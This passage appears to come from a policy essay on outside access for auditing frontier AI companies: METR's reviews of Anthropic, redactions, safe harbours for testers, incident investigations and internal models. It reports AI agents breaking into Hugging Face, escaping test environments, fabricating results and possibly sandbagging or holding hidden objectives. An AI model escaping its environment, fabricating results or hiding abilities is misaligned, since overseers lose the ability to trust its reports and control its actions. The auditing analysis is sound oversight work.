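METR later examined the same subject in Anthropic's August report, using extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This judgement concerns how much AI speeds up work inside the company, so publishing the weights or filling in a longer checklist would not have produced it.

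The public still has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that redactions had occurred, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. The loss is more serious because, according to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

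A contract can also let a company suppress an outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic redact or block the review. Anthropic removed nothing. However, if a company blocked a review, the public might never learn that it existed, so a set of published reviews with no redactions is weak evidence that the company tolerates criticism.

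An outside reviewer who sees a document both with and without redactions can judge whether the cuts hide a weak part of the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both versions of its draft and answered follow-up questions with further private evidence.

Vetted access can answer more questions about a company than publication can, as long as the reviewers are competent and free to disagree. But the company usually chooses the reviewers, the dates, the data and the length of the visit, and it can decline to invite the same reviewers back. A company can impose these limits without acting in bad faith. OpenAI helped METR in many ways but still decided which period and questions METR could investigate.

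### Access without an invitation

Independent testers of closed models have the least protection. To test a safeguard properly, they have to attack it, and a company may respond by suspending their accounts or threatening to sue. OpenAI automatically blocked hacking-related requests even from METR's invited investigators until it lifted the blocks for them, which it would not do for an ordinary customer.

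A legal safe harbour would stop companies from punishing testers who act in good faith. It could require testers to report dangerous flaws privately first, avoid other people's data and do no more damage than the test requires. Companies could fairly worry that real attackers would claim the same protection. Asking testers to register would reduce this problem, but companies should not control the register, because they could use it to exclude critics. A safe harbour would protect only people testing with queries, and would not give anyone a right to see weights or records.

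An auditing system would need rules on reporting and professional conduct as well as access. Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit state what the auditors could see and how they worked. Brundage and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that system cards still rarely do this in detail. Financial auditors follow common professional standards and face legal restrictions on conflicts of interest, whereas AI auditors mostly negotiate their terms with each company separately.

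METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its six days at OpenAI were enough to produce a useful account of events but not to study their causes. As long as the process is voluntary, the company with the most to hide can refuse. A law could instead require an investigation after any incident above a set level of severity, as many countries do for air accidents.

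Governments could also station their own evaluators inside companies. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Companies could not drop inspectors with legal powers for writing a harsh report, and these inspectors could examine a model before its release. The European AI Office already has powers to evaluate models, and Illinois requires independent audits.

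Government inspectors might report only to officials, and a government that wants its country's companies to win, or buys their models for its army, may prefer not to find problems. Inspectors would also need a great deal of skill. The investigators in the British sandbagging game had direct access to the models and still accused every innocent one.

### Models that companies never release

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. Licence tests and component checklists could not have covered it because there was no release to check. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company's main model, so OpenAI could have earned full marks for a public product while using a more dangerous model internally. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but only the state receives them.

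METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an exception. It assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. According to The Decoder, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive private information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or fabricating results.

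The exercise was a voluntary pilot, so it can't show what happens at companies that stayed out. METR (2025) had announced that it would assess the risk from each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results for the industry. The exercise still had the right scope, because a company-wide assessment can include an internal model that never gets a name, a licence or a system card.

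### Which access answers which question

The table gives the least disclosure or access an outsider with enough time and skill would need to answer each question. The last column shows whether anyone could answer the question by downloading the weights.

| Question | Least disclosure or access needed | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company's chat product give dangerous answers? | Queries, with legal protection for testers | No, because the product adds its own filters |
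| How well does the model refuse without those filters? | Queries to the unfiltered model | Yes |
| Can an attacker remove its safety training? | Fine-tuning, through an interface or on a downloaded copy | Yes |
| Is the model hiding a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning on correct examples of the task | Often, if the examiner has suitable examples |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | No known level of access settles this reliably | No |
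| Were the test questions in the training data? | A search of the data by a trusted inspector | No |
| What did the developer's safety filter miss? | The filter, and samples of the data before and after filtering | No |
| Did the company run the tests it reported, on the version it released? | Original test logs and a saved copy of the tested model | No |
| Did the company follow its safety framework? | Decision records and private interviews with staff | No |
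| What caused an incident? | Complete logs, the models involved, staff interviews and searches of the training data | No |
| How risky are the models used only inside the company? | The unreleased models and records of how staff use them | No |
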